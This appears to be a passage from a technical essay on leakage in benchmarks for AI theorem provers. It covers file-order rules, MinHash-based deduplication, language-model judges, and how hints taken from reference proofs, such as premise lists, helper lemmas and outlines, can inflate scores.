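A prompt can follow the order rule and still contain a proof from the test set. Ryan and colleagues call this cross-theorem leakage. It could happen in their August 2026 pilot study whenever two test theorems came from the same file, because each prompt contained the file up to its target theorem.

Before the experiment, they fixed the order of all the candidates from the test set of CoqStoq, Thompson and colleagues' benchmark. Whenever they dropped a theorem because of its prompt, they took the next eligible candidate and checked again. They had to recheck because the replacement's prompt might contain the proof of a theorem already in the set, or one of those theorems' prompts might contain the replacement's proof.

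This procedure leaves at most one test theorem per file. That may be why the project hoare-tut, which has 25 theorems in the benchmark, supplied only one of the 100. Ryan and colleagues do not report how many theorems they replaced.

They may not have needed to replace any. If the second theorem were new, a person proving it would have the first proof available, so the proof is legitimate help. Seeing it there also cannot help a model prove the first theorem, because each model attempted every theorem once, in a separate prompt. But a prover that remembers earlier problems could see the first theorem's proof while attempting the second, then reuse it when asked to prove the first. For such a prover, the tester should either separate the theorems as Ryan and colleagues did or clear the memory between attempts.

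The audit is useful for any prover. Ryan and colleagues searched every final prompt for reference proofs and recorded a cryptographic hash of each prompt, a short code that changes if the text changes. Before generating any proofs, their software confirmed that the prompts still matched the recorded hashes, so the audit applies to the text the models received. Checking only the retrieval corpus would miss a mistake made while assembling the prompts.

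The six models produced 21 accepted proofs in 600 attempts, covering 15 theorems. Gemma 4 produced 12, Llama 3.3 eight, DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite one and the other three none. A fixed script of standard Coq tactics solved seven of the 100 theorems, including four of the 15 that the models proved. Many failures had little to do with mathematics. For example, 98 of Qwen 3.5's 100 answers were cut off, and 93 of DeepSeek's had syntax errors. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how much the earlier source text helped. They are also not comparable with Rango's scores, which come from a specially trained model with ten minutes per theorem.

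### Where file order falls short

The order of theorems in a file can differ from the order in which people wrote them. In the Isabelle tutorial, `rev_app` comes before `rev_rev`, so the rule treats it as older than the failed attempt at `rev_rev` that showed the need for it. Maintainers may also move a theorem to an earlier file, or add a general result near the start of the library that makes an old theorem a special case. Kaliszyk and Urban note that contributors often write Mizar articles in isolation and that others rework them much later, if at all.

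A tester could instead use the version of the library from just before someone added the target. This would exclude later rewriting, but it would often exclude the theorem's helper lemmas too, because authors often add them together with the theorem. Excluding a lemma that a capable prover could have found by itself might make the test closer to work on a new theorem.

The rule can also be too strict. It excludes every file that the target's file does not import, including files that are years older, even though someone proving a new theorem could import them. The list of imports is also a mild hint, since the author may have chosen it with the finished proof in mind.

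Comments can also leak a proof when the prompt includes raw source text. A note at the top of a file may outline a proof that comes much further down, and it passes the rule because it appears before the theorem.

The rule allows the prover to use an earlier theorem that is nearly the same as the target. Kaliszyk and Urban give an example from their Flyspeck experiments. The target, `COMPLEX_MUL_CNJ`, is that a complex number times its conjugate, in either order, equals the square of its absolute value. An earlier theorem, `COMPLEX_NORM_POW_2`, already covers one of the two orders. The human proof repeats much of the longer argument, while the automated prover used the earlier theorem. This broke no rule, but it is weak evidence that the prover could prove the fact from scratch.

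Different theorems can raise the same problem if they share a proof. Yang and colleagues show two neighboring theorems about quaternions, a four-dimensional extension of the complex numbers, whose proofs are both `rw [conj_mul, conj_conj]`. A prover that retrieves the first proof can copy it to solve the second. If the author wrote the two theorems together, neither proof was available at the time, but one still comes before the other in the file.

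## Finding the same theorem under another name

PROMISE excludes the target by name, but this does not stop it from retrieving a near-duplicate. Ahn and colleagues print such a case as their motivating example. The target is `akernel_invs`, a lemma about calls to the seL4 kernel. It assumes that the kernel's invariants (conditions that should always hold) are true before the call and that, unless the event is an interrupt, the current thread is running. It concludes that the invariants still hold afterwards and that the current thread is running or idle. PROMISE's top structural match was `akernel_invs_det_ext`, which makes the same claim about a more detailed model of the kernel's state. The two statements differ in one type:

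```
akernel_invs:          (call_kernel e) :: (unit, unit) s_monad
akernel_invs_det_ext:  (call_kernel e) :: (unit, det_ext) s_monad
```

Their proofs are identical:

```
unfolding call_kernel_def
by (wpsimp wp: activate_invs simp: active_from_running)
```

A prover could not cite the twin to prove the target because their types do not match, but it could copy the twin's proof verbatim.

PROMISE's template leaves out three lemma names, which the model has to fill in. It can get `call_kernel_def` from the constant in the goal, and it may find the other two in the prompt's list of suggested lemmas.

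Ahn and colleagues present the example as good retrieval because the twin has the same structure as the target and its proof follows the same steps. This fairly describes how the tool could help in practice. A maintainer who adds a second version of a lemma would normally copy the first one's proof, and automating this saves work. But PROMISE's success on `akernel_invs` is evidence that it can reuse a proof, and only weak evidence that it could have found the proof if neither lemma had existed.

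The effect of the order rule depends on which lemma comes first. In General Dynamics C4 Systems' *AInvs* (2014), an older copy of the seL4 file, the target comes first and the twin directly after it. The two proofs are identical there too, but longer, so someone later shortened both in the same way. The file has changed since, most recently in August 2024 according to seL4's *invariant-abstract*, a directory listing from mid-2025. If the order is still the same, the rule would hide the twin from a prover working on `akernel_invs`, but would not hide `akernel_invs` from a prover working on the twin.

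The order may also explain why Rango failed on this lemma. Ahn and colleagues' Isabelle version of Rango retrieved a longer proof that begins with a case split, and they blame its keyword search. But the twin shares nearly every identifier with the target, so a keyword search should have ranked it at or near the top. Their version may have kept Rango's limit to earlier proofs, which would have excluded the twin. If so, the example is weak evidence about which search method is better.

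### Comparing statements

To catch a twin like this without relying on file order, a tester has to compare the theorems themselves. Ye and colleagues did this in August 2026 for their retrieval study on Lean Workbook, a collection of competition-style problems translated into Lean. Its theorems don't build on one another, so the order rule does not apply, and the collection contains many restatements of the same problem.

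Ye and colleagues started with machine-written proofs released by the developers of another prover, Goedel-Prover. They rechecked the proofs in Lean and kept 20,554 theorems with valid ones. These theorems form about 211 million pairs, too many to compare in detail, so the researchers first used a fast method called MinHash to find pairs worth checking.

MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity of two sets, which is the number of items they share divided by the number of items in either. Here the items are shingles, short overlapping runs of text from a theorem's statement. A hash function gives each shingle an effectively random number, and the program records the smallest number for each statement. Every shingle in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the probability that two statements have the same minimum equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with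 128 hash functions gives each statement a signature of 128 numbers.

Comparing all the signatures would still take too long. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids this by dividing each signature into bands, in this case 32 bands of four numbers. Two statements become a candidate pair if they agree on all four numbers in at least one band:

```
J(A, B)      = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|
P(candidate) = 1 - (1 - J^4)^32
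```

A pair with a similarity of 0.2 has a 5% chance of becoming a candidate. The chance rises to 64% at 0.42, which Ye and colleagues give as the approximate threshold, to 99% at 0.6, and to practically 100% at 0.8. The method produced 2,362,946 candidate pairs, about 1% of all possible pairs.

Ye and colleagues then compared each candidate pair directly. They counted two theorems as duplicates if the pair passed any of these tests:

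- The statements are identical up to the names of variables, once Lean has filled in everything the author left implicit. Logicians call this alpha equivalence.
- The statements' n-grams (runs of a fixed number of symbols) have a Jaccard similarity above 0.8.
- The n-grams of the docstrings, the informal descriptions attached to the theorems, have a similarity above 0.8.
- The sets of symbols in the statements have a similarity above 0.95, with at least five symbols, and the statements' n-grams have a similarity above 0.6.

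The last test needs its extra conditions because competition inequalities tend to use the same few symbols.

The Isabelle examples show how much these tests can differ. The two seL4 statements share 33 of 39 three-symbol runs, a similarity of 0.85, so the n-gram test would catch them. The renaming test would not, because the types differ. The statement `rev (rev xs) = xs` and the same statement with `ys` are identical up to renaming but share only one of nine runs, a similarity of 0.11, so only the renaming test would catch them. Both tests miss entry (d) from the list example, `reverse_involutive`, because its statement uses the word "involutive" in place of the equation.

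The renamed list theorem also shows a possible gap in the first stage. At a similarity of 0.11, a pair has about a 0.5% chance of becoming a candidate, so it would almost never reach the test for renaming. Replacing variable names with standard ones before making the shingles would fix this, but Ye and colleagues do not describe such a step. Small changes affect the similarity of longer statements less. In a long inequality, changing one constant may leave the similarity above 0.8, even if the new constant makes the theorem much harder to prove.

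Ye and colleagues grouped the duplicates into clusters, the largest of which had 106 theorems, and kept one theorem from each. They left out another test based on embeddings, the vectors that a language model computes to represent meaning, because it chained distinct theorems together. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one cluster, even when A and C have little in common.

Deduplication removed 6,935 theorems that were identical up to renaming and 2,651 near-duplicates, leaving 10,968, a reduction of 46.6%. Ye and colleagues then held out 1,000 theorems for the test and built the library from the other 9,968. If they had split the original collection at random, many test theorems would have had an exact duplicate in the library.

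### Language models as judges

Ye and colleagues used the model under test, Qwen3.5-397B, to write the library's proofs. They could not build Lean files for 384 of the 9,968 theorems. The model attempted each of the other 9,584 once, and Lean accepted 5,546 of its proofs. The library contained no human proofs and none of Goedel-Prover's, so a held-out theorem's reference proof could not be in it. The remaining risk was that the library held a proof of a nearly identical theorem that the earlier tests had missed.

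To look for such cases, they asked five language models to compare each held-out theorem with its 64 nearest neighbors in the library. The models saw the statements and docstrings, along with the neighbors' proofs. The models were told to report a leak if any neighbor was the same problem up to renaming, changed constants or a trivial rewrite, or if it contained the answer or a proof that would work if copied. A neighbor that only shared a topic or technique did not count.

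No prompt in the study contained more than 64 retrieved proofs, so with the full library, the judges should have seen every proof that relevant retrieval could put in a prompt. They would have missed a near-duplicate ranked below the top 64, but it would not have reached the prompt either.

| Judges reporting a leak | Held-out theorems | Theorems left if the cutoff is this many judges |
|---|---|---|
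| 0 | 624 | – |
| 1 | 120 | 624 |
| 2 | 57 | 744 |
| 3 | 37 | 801 |
| 4 | 56 | 838 |
| 5 | 106 | 894 |

Ye and colleagues removed the 256 of 1,000 theorems that at least two judges had flagged, leaving 744. That is a high number for a collection that had already been deduplicated, and it suggests that comparing text and symbols misses many cases. But not all 256 are near-duplicates, because the judges could also flag a different theorem whose proof happened to fit.

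Lean could check part of that second condition. A tester could paste each neighbor's proof into the held-out theorem and see whether Lean accepts it, which would take at most 64,000 runs for the 1,000 theorems. This test would miss proofs that need a small change, and it would flag some harmless cases, since a generic one-line proof can work for many unrelated theorems.

The choice of cutoff matters more than Ye and colleagues suggest. They point out that the judges were unanimous on 730 theorems and that only 94 received two or three flags, the range in which they consider the threshold decisive. Raising the cutoff to three would have kept another 57 theorems. But for someone worried about leakage, the more relevant change is lowering the cutoff to one, which would remove the 120 uncertain theorems that one judge flagged. All 120 stayed in the test, where they make up 16% of the 744 theorems.

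The agreement between the judges is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all five are Claude models (four versions of Opus and one of Sonnet). Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the verdicts are not independent across model families. Models from one developer may have similar training and so overlook the same disguised duplicates, in which case five votes for "clean" may be little stronger evidence than one. It would help to add judges from other developers or have mathematicians label a sample of the theorems, but Ye and colleagues report neither. The judges were not assessing their own family's work, though, since the prover was a Qwen model.

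### What the retrieved proofs added

On the 744 remaining theorems, Ye and colleagues compared prompts with no exemplars, prompts with proofs drawn at random from the library, and prompts with the proofs of the most similar theorems. The retriever measured similarity by comparing embeddings of the statements. Each theorem got one attempt per run with no chance to repair a failed proof, and the table gives the average of three runs.

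| Prompt | Library size | Solve rate | Gain over zero-shot (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | – | 49.5% | – |
| 8 random proofs | 5,546 | 49.6% | 0.1 |
| 8 relevant proofs | 5,546 | 53.4% | 3.9 |
| 16 relevant proofs | 5,546 | 54.1% | 4.6 |
| 32 relevant proofs | 5,546 | 52.9% | 3.4 |
| 64 relevant proofs | 5,546 | 54.8% | 5.3 |
| 8 relevant proofs | 1,000 | 52.8% | 3.3 |
| 8 relevant proofs | 2,000 | 52.2% | 2.6 |
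| 8 relevant proofs | 4,000 | 53.7% | 4.2 |

Random proofs did not help, so the gain depends on which proofs the model sees. That result does not rule out leakage, because a near-duplicate of the target proof is also highly relevant.

The results for smaller libraries are better evidence. With a library of 1,000 proofs, a random 18% of the full one, the gain was 3.3 points, compared with 3.9 for the full library. If the whole gain came from near-duplicates the judges had missed, with one in the library for each affected theorem, the smaller library would contain about 18% of them and the gain should have dropped to about 0.7 points. The solve rates varied by up to about one point from run to run, which is too little to explain the difference between 0.7 and 3.3. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from material that is plentiful in the library, such as common techniques for proving inequalities.

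Ye and colleagues rely on the count of verbatim copies described earlier. Ignoring comments and spacing, they found that 322 of the 351 newly solved instances were not copies. They conclude from this that the library supplies reusable structure rather than a catalog of answers.

However, retrieval does not account for all 351 instances. Three runs on 744 theorems make 2,232 instances, and a gain of 3.9 points is about 87 of them. If the model solved 351 new instances for a net gain of only 87, it must also have failed on about 264 that it had solved zero-shot. The model's output varies between attempts, so many theorems probably switched between solved and unsolved, in both directions, by chance.

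The 29 verbatim copies are 8% of the newly solved instances, but they equal a third of the net gain. If all 29 were leaks and the model would have failed without them, the real gain would be about 58 instances, or 2.6 points. That is still a clear improvement, although copies with small changes could reduce it further.

It is also unlikely that all 29 were leaks, because many proofs in this collection are short and similar. Two of the four retrieved proofs that Ye and colleagues print are a single call to `nlinarith`, a Lean tactic that proves inequalities by combining known ones. A proof can include hints for the tactic, such as the fact that a certain square is not negative. For an inequality in *x*, *y* and *z*, the obvious squares to use are those of *x* − *y*, *y* − *z* and *z* − *x*. A model could easily write the same line for two different theorems, especially when it also wrote the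 proofs in the library.

To measure how often this happens, a tester could count the zero-shot proofs that match one of the retriever's eight proofs word for word. The retriever always returns the same eight for a given theorem, and the model did not see them in the zero-shot condition, so any matches would be coincidences. If matches were about as common as with retrieval, the 29 copies would be no cause for concern. Ye and colleagues do not report this count. They also ran every condition on all 1,000 held-out theorems but give results only for the 744 that were not flagged. A much larger gain from retrieval on the 256 flagged theorems would suggest that the judges had found real leaks.

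They do trace two successes in detail, and both look like ordinary help. In one, the target is to show that for *x* between 0 and 1,

```
|x(x - 1)(x^6 + 2x^4 + 3x^2 + 4)| < 5/2
```

The obvious approach, bounding the two factors separately by 1/4 and 10, gives only "at most 5/2", which isn't quite enough. One of the retrieved theorems states the bound of 1/4, and its proof uses the hint that the square of *x* − 1/2 is not negative. The model used this hint too, but it first showed that the product inside the absolute value is never positive, a step that neither of the two retrieved proofs in the trace contains.

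In the other example, the fourth powers of three positive numbers sum to 3, and the target consists of three separate bounds. The model built its proof from 11 intermediate results. The reference proof splits the goal into its three parts and gives `nlinarith` the same list of hints for each. Six of the reference proof's nine auxiliary inequalities do not appear in the model's proof.

For each theorem, the model failed in all three zero-shot runs, but succeeded in two of the three runs with relevant proofs and one of the three with random proofs. Because it also succeeded with random proofs, the relevant ones were not strictly necessary, so even these traces do not establish that retrieval made the difference.

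### Proofs in ordinary language

Near-duplicates are harder to find when the proofs are in ordinary language. The same theorem can appear in several textbooks under different names and in different notation, and a tester cannot rely on a proof assistant to compare the statements. If a change of notation causes an n-gram comparison to miss a duplicate, a retriever that searches by meaning may still return it.

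Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Language Models are Mimetic Theorem Provers*, built a retriever of this kind, called Dual RAG. A language model first divides textbooks into passages, keeping each theorem with its proof and any examples. It then adds notes on where the theorem might be useful and which techniques its proof uses. For the target, it analyzes the likely difficulties and roughly sketches a proof. The system compares these expanded texts, so it can match a target with a proof that uses the same idea even if the two statements look different.

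The evaluation of Dual RAG used 100 exercises, 25 from each of four graduate-level textbooks, and the system searched those same textbooks. Mathematically trained graders gave each proof 1 point if it was correct, half a point if it had minor errors and 0 otherwise. The table shows the scores as percentages, and "basic" means ordinary embedding search.

| Model | Retrieval | Probability | High-dimensional probability | Real analysis | Topology |
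|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 62 | 90 | 80 | 64 |
| | Basic | 70 | 94 | 86 | 82 |
| | Dual RAG | 82 | 96 | 90 | 88 |
| OpenAI o1 | None | 54 | 92 | 60 | 68 |
| | Basic | 64 | 92 | 68 | 78 |
| | Dual RAG | 76 | 98 | 76 | 86 |

Dual RAG improved every score, although a difference of 8 points is only two more correct proofs out of 25. Both models are also old by late 2026 standards, and a current model might gain less.

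The main text of the paper describes no filter to keep a target's own proof out of the search. Using exercises as targets provides most of the separation between the test and the searchable material, since textbooks usually leave exercises for the reader to prove. This probably keeps out most of the reference proofs, but a book may prove an exercise's result in a later chapter, include a solution at the back, or prove a more general theorem from which the exercise follows immediately.

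Yang, Huang and colleagues' main example shows how close a retrieved proof can be without being a leak. The exercise asks for a proof that, if the expected sum of independent Poisson random variables grows without limit, the ratio of the actual sum to the expected sum almost surely approaches 1. DeepSeek-R1 failed without retrieval. With retrieval, it found a theorem about a sequence of events in the same textbook. The theorem's proof first shows convergence along a subsequence, and the model adapted this method to give a correct proof. Textbook authors often set exercises to practice a method readers have just seen, and a student would have had the same page available. The success still shows only that the model can apply a method it has been given. The paper similarly reports no significant improvement on problems that need a fundamentally new technique.

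The data needed for a better check already exist. For every exercise, Yang, Huang and colleagues marked by hand the textbook passages that would help most, to measure how many of them each retriever found. If a book contained a proof of the exercise itself, that proof would very likely be among the marked passages. Someone could read these passages, label any that prove the same result as the exercise, and recalculate the scores without the affected exercises.

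The last test by Yang, Huang and colleagues used a research problem from online advertising auctions about making decisions with limited feedback. The system searched arXiv, a preprint server, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a proof that experts judged essentially correct, with minor adjustments needed. The proof takes a lemma from a December 2020 paper and its overall structure from a January 2024 paper. Neither paper is likely to contain the solution, because the researchers say the problem remained unsolved until late 2024. But Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in 2025, so a solution may have been online by the time of the search, and they mention no date limit in the main text. A date limit would resemble the order rule for formal libraries and have the same weakness, because an older paper may already prove the result in different notation.

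## Hints taken from the reference proof

A prompt can pass all the filters described so far and still reveal part of the reference proof. It may list the premises the proof used, state lemmas written only for that proof, outline the argument, or give the proof's length. None of this is proof text, so searching for the target's name or comparing statements will not find it.

The hint "use `rev_app`", entry (f) of the list example, is a small case of leakage. The prover is allowed to use this lemma, but the hint spares it the search for the lemma.

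### What a list of premises is worth

Suppose a proof needs three premises. In the Lean library that Yang and colleagues used, a theorem can cite about 33,000 earlier statements on average. The number of ways to choose three premises depends heavily on how many candidates there are:

```
from 33,000:  33,000 · 32,999 · 32,998 / 6  ≈  6,000,000,000,000
from 100:     100 · 99 · 98 / 6             =  161,700
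from 3:                                        1
```

The middle line is for a retriever that returns 100 candidates, including the right three. A list taken from the reference proof contains exactly those three, so it removes the need both to retrieve candidates and to choose among them.

These numbers greatly overstate how much real provers gain, because a model given a goal about reversed lists would never consider most of the library anyway. The list also doesn't give the whole proof. The hint "use `rev_app`" doesn't mention induction on `xs`, and the lemma doesn't help until the prover has started that induction. But if the model is told that the list is complete, it can infer that it needs no other lemmas.

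Researchers made this distinction long before language models. The Mizar benchmark of Alama and colleagues has a "chainy" version and a "bushy" version, and in the bushy one each problem comes with only the premises its existing proof needs. On Flyspeck, Kaliszyk and Urban's provers solved about 43% of the theorems when given only the premises recorded from the existing proofs, and 39% when a program chose the premises. The time limits differed, but the small gap suggests that a good selection program can recover much of the advantage of having the recorded premises.

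*VeriSoftBench* makes a similar comparison for language models, using 500 theorems from 23 software-verification projects. In its curated setting, the prompt contains the definitions and lemmas that the reference proof uses from other files, along with any definitions these depend on. In its full setting, the prompt contains statements from the whole repository. Both settings leave out the lemmas in the target's own file. For the 21 repositories of ordinary size, curation cuts the average context from about 45,000 tokens to about 5,400.

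| Model | Full repository | Curated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.8% | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.2% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.8% | 12.6% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 5.2% | 5.6% |

The benchmark's developers call the curated setting a diagnostic because no real user could supply such a list, and they say it does not leak the target proof. The setting does not reveal the proof's text, but the lemmas on the list are chosen directly from the proof.

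The gap between the columns probably understates how much the curated list helps. Two of the repositories, with 119 of the 500 theorems, are too large for the models' context windows. For these, the full setting also starts with everything on the list and fills the remaining space with other statements, so the prompt always contains the needed premises. An ordinary search tool could miss some of them.

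The full setting also contains useful material that the list leaves out. For example, the target `soundness_to_u32` is closely related to `soundness_to_u64`, a theorem elsewhere in its repository. The reference proof doesn't use `soundness_to_u64`, so only the full setting includes it. *VeriSoftBench* presents the proof of `soundness_to_u64` as a pattern the model can follow, but it also describes a rule of showing only statements, so it is unclear how much of that proof the models saw.

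A short list also helps by removing distractions. In *Can Large Language Models Verify System Software?*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2025) tested four models on FSCQ, a file system with machine-checked proofs in Coq. The models failed on some theorems with very short proofs when given the usual long prompt, but succeeded when given prompts written by hand with only the essential definitions. Giving Gemini 1.5 Pro a million tokens of context instead of 128,000 brought no improvement.

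### Lemmas written for one proof

Helper lemmas may reveal more than a list of premises does. On a subset of 100 theorems, *VeriSoftBench* also tested Gemini 3 Pro with the statements of the lemmas that come before the target in the same file. Its solve rate rose from 41% to 65%. These lemmas pass the order rule, and a person adding one more theorem to the file would have them. But people often write such lemmas to prove a particular theorem, as the Isabelle tutorial does with `rev_app`, and in that case the statements show how they broke the proof into steps.

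*RLMEval* (Poiroux, Bosselut and Kunčak, 2025) uses two test modes to deal with this problem. Its 613 theorems come from six Lean projects, each with a blueprint that sets out the main steps in ordinary mathematical language and links them to formal statements. In easy mode, the model can use both the blueprint theorems and the project's other theorems, called auxiliary lemmas. In normal mode, it gets only the blueprint theorems and has to prove any other intermediate results itself.

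The difference can be large because, as Poiroux and colleagues point out, auxiliary lemmas often make up more than 75% of a project's theorems. This is true of four of their six projects. The average is lower, at 68.3%, mainly because the share is only 15.9% in FLT3, a number theory project.

With 128 attempts at each theorem, their best model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, solved 8.8% of theorems in normal mode and 14.7% in easy mode. Adding an informal proof to the prompt raised these rates to 10.3% and 16.7%. The auxiliary lemmas in easy mode therefore raised this model's success rate by about six points, while a complete informal proof raised it by only about two.

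Normal mode is only a rough way to remove helper lemmas. It keeps blueprint theorems that the project's authors may have planned as steps toward the target, and removes general-purpose lemmas that any prover could fairly use. A tester could be more precise by checking which theorems cite each lemma. If only the target cites a lemma, directly or through other helpers, the author probably wrote it for that proof.

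Pham, Karimov and colleagues (2026), in *TheoremBench*, put the help into the theorem statement itself. They started from Lean proofs of nearly a hundred classical theorems. In the premised version of their benchmark, the earlier results that a proof uses become explicit assumptions. Applied to the list example, this would give:

```
theorem rev_rev_premised
    (rev_app : ∀ xs ys : List α,
       rev (xs ++ ys) = rev ys ++ rev xs)
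    (xs : List α) : rev (rev xs) = xs
```

The prover can now use `rev_app` without finding or proving it. The benchmark includes the supporting lemmas as separate tasks. The table gives solve rates for the main theorems, with 64 attempts per theorem.

| Model | Plain statement | With premises |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 5.3% | 26.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 5.3% | 12.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 5.3% | 7.0% |
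| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 3.5% | 3.5% |

These percentages fit a sample of 57 theorems. If so, DeepSeek's model went from solving three theorems to 15, and Kimina's from three to four. Pham and colleagues conclude that premises help only models that can use them. This seems right, although a difference of one theorem would erase Kimina's gain.

The premised version of a theorem can also be trivial to prove. Entry (d) of the list example, `reverse_involutive`, is an extreme case because its whole proof is the name of the theorem it restates. Its premised version would assume exactly what the prover has to show. Formal developments often end with a short theorem that repackages a long lemma. It would therefore be worth checking how many of the 12 theorems that DeepSeek's model gained are trivial in this way, by trying to close each goal with a single assumption.

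### Outlines, descriptions and lengths

An outline gives away the order of the steps as well as the results they use. *Live Lean Triathlon* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 110 theorems, compares two kinds of outline with no outline. The bare-statement mode provides only the formal statement and the definitions it needs. The blueprint-guided mode adds a proof in ordinary language, divided into lemmas. The sketch-guided mode instead adds the intermediate lemmas in Lean, with `sorry` in place of their proofs.

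On 20 of the theorems, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 40% from the bare statement and 70% with either kind of outline. It reached that rate faster and at lower cost with the Lean sketch, probably because it didn't have to translate the steps into Lean.

With outlines, DeepSeek v4 Pro did about as well as Claude. Without one, it took much longer but solved at least 15 of the 20 theorems, more than Claude solved with an outline. Outlines therefore do not seem to have raised its score. Six of the theorems probably have no finished formal proof, since their files contain at most 32 lines of code and the other 14 have at least 161. If so, DeepSeek v4 Pro proved at least one theorem that had no formal reference proof to leak.

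The blueprints are also easier to follow than ordinary published proofs. While building the benchmark, Cao and colleagues had a language-model agent try to formalize each one. When the agent failed because of a gap or an ambiguity, they rewrote the informal proof, often by splitting a hard argument into explicit lemmas. A model might do worse with a proof that nobody had revised this way.

A hint can also describe a missing theorem without naming it. In *Re²Math*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 860 places where a proof in a research paper relies on a result from elsewhere, and tested models on 200 of them. The model sees the proof up to the citation and has to find a source with a theorem that fills the gap. In the assisted version, it also gets a short description of the missing theorem's role. The description must not contain the theorem's title, its authors, the title of the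 source or any identifier that would lead to it.

In one example from algebra, the hint describes the needed result as the polynomial gluing property of Steinberg groups but does not mention the 1983 paper by Tulenbaev that the author had cited. The phrase is almost as specific as a title, yet Lyu and colleagues found that searching for nearly the same words could fail to turn up a usable source. For `rev_rev`, a similar hint would be "use the lemma about reversing two joined lists". If only one lemma in the library fits that description, the hint reveals as much as the lemma's name would.

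Removing identifiers is also difficult. One annotator checked 120 entries and found that 22 of the hints still broke the rules. This does not affect the benchmark's main score, because the models get no hint in that test. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, found a valid theorem for 7.0% of the gaps.

Even a clean hint reveals the missing theorem's role, which models usually fail to work out themselves. Without the hint, the seven models described the role correctly in 2.0% to 43.5% of cases. However, Kimi K2 Thinking, the model with 43.5%, found a valid theorem for only 3.5% of the gaps, so knowing what kind of result to look for is far from enough to find one.

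The length of the reference proof is a weaker hint. A prover given the information that `rev_rev` has a two-command proof can ignore every longer attempt. Length also indicates difficulty. In the FSCQ study, GPT-4o proved 38% of the theorems overall and 57% of those whose human proof was shorter than 64 tokens, and no model proved a theorem whose human proof was longer than 512 tokens. None of these benchmarks appears to put the length in the prompt, so its effect on the score is unknown. But a tester could reveal it by accident, for example by allowing more time for theorems with longer reference proofs.

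The theorem statement can also contain a hint. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out that most theorem-proving benchmarks include the final answer in the formal statement. If a competition problem is to find the largest constant that satisfies an inequality, the formal version usually gives the constant, and the system only has to prove that it is correct. They call this "Easy Mode" and propose a "Hard Mode" in which the system has to find the answer first.

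### Hints that lower the score

A hint does not always inflate a score. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested theorem hints on IneqMath, their collection of olympiad-level inequalities. The models wrote solutions in ordinary language, and other language models graded the final answer and the steps.

In one experiment, on 200 problems, the prompt contained theorems that the dataset lists as relevant to each problem's solution. Accuracy rose for every model tested, with the largest gain, 11 points, for o3-mini. In another, the prompt contained the one or two theorems that occur most often in the training set, whether or not they suited the problem. This lowered the accuracy of o3-mini, o4-mini and Grok 3 mini but raised that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second experiment used only 40 problems, so each one counts for 2.5 points.

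Sheng and colleagues suggest that irrelevant theorems distract weaker models. This is plausible, but their examples also raise doubts about the scoring. In one problem, *a*, *b* and *c* are the sides of a triangle and add up to 3, and the task is to find the largest *C* for which

```
a² + b² + c² + 4abc/3 ≥ C
```

The answer is 13/3. Without a hint, o4-mini guessed it by checking special cases. With a hint about the inequalities between means, it showed that a² + b² + c² is at least 3 and that *abc* is at most 1, and concluded that the expression is at least 3 + 4/3. The paper marks this solution as correct, but the last step is invalid because it needs *abc* to be at least 1.

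The paper's example of a harmful hint has a similar problem. Adding the same theorem about means to an unrelated inequality led the model to abandon a detailed derivation and check a single case. But the paper also marks the abandoned derivation as correct, even though it relies on a bound that fails when one of the variables is very small.

Some of the 11-point gain may therefore come from invalid solutions that look more rigorous because they cite a suitable theorem. A proof assistant would reject such solutions, so hints cannot raise a formal prover's score in this way. Hints could still lower the score by distracting the model.

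### When guided proving is a fair test

Hints from a reference proof are legitimate when the task is to use that proof. Someone formalizing a published theorem can work from the published proof, so a test that provides blueprints is realistic for that job. The table lists settings roughly in order of how much of the reference proof the model sees.

| Setting | What the model gets beyond the statement and definitions | When a user would have it |
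|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, bare statement | No outline or project lemmas | Always |
| Poiroux and colleagues, normal mode | The project's earlier main theorems | Once the project has reached this point |
| Poiroux and colleagues, easy mode | The auxiliary lemmas as well | If someone has already written them |
| Lyu and colleagues, assisted | The role of the missing theorem | If the user knows what kind of result is missing |
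| *VeriSoftBench*, curated | The project lemmas that the proof uses | Only once the proof exists |
| Pham and colleagues, premised | The results the proof uses, as assumptions | Only once the proof exists |
| Cao and colleagues, blueprint-guided | The argument in ordinary language | If there is an informal proof |
| Cao and colleagues, sketch-guided | The intermediate steps in Lean | If someone has planned the formal proof |

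The order is debatable in places. A Lean sketch omits the reasons that a blueprint gives, but it saves the work of translating the proof into Lean. The effect on the score also depends on the model. An informal proof added 1.5 points for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B in normal mode, and a blueprint added 30 for Claude Opus 4.7, though on different theorems.

The FSCQ study used a different kind of help, human proofs of other theorems. Qin and colleagues randomly chose half of FSCQ's theorems to supply these proofs and tested the models only on the other half. Each prompt included the human proofs of the chosen theorems that came before the target. This split keeps the target's own proof out of the prompt, but it can still let in the proof of a near-duplicate theorem. The human proofs greatly improved the models' results, and GPT-4o scored 38% with them. The researchers also compared the models' proofs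 with human ones and found no duplicates, which is some evidence against memorization. Comparing the models' proofs with those in the prompt would test for copying more directly.

Whatever help the model gets, the tester should describe the task as guided proving and compare the score only with others obtained with the same help. Gemini 3 Pro's results on *VeriSoftBench* show how a careless comparison could mislead. The model scored 65% on a smaller set of theorems with same-file lemmas and 34.8% on the full benchmark, and the developers warn that the two scores are not directly comparable. Without the lemmas, it solved 41% of the smaller set, so the lemmas account for 24 of the 30 points between the two scores, and the choice of theorems accounts for the other six.

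## Whether the model met the proof in training

Keeping the reference proof out of the prompt does not guarantee a test free of leakage, because the model may have already stored the proof in its weights during training.

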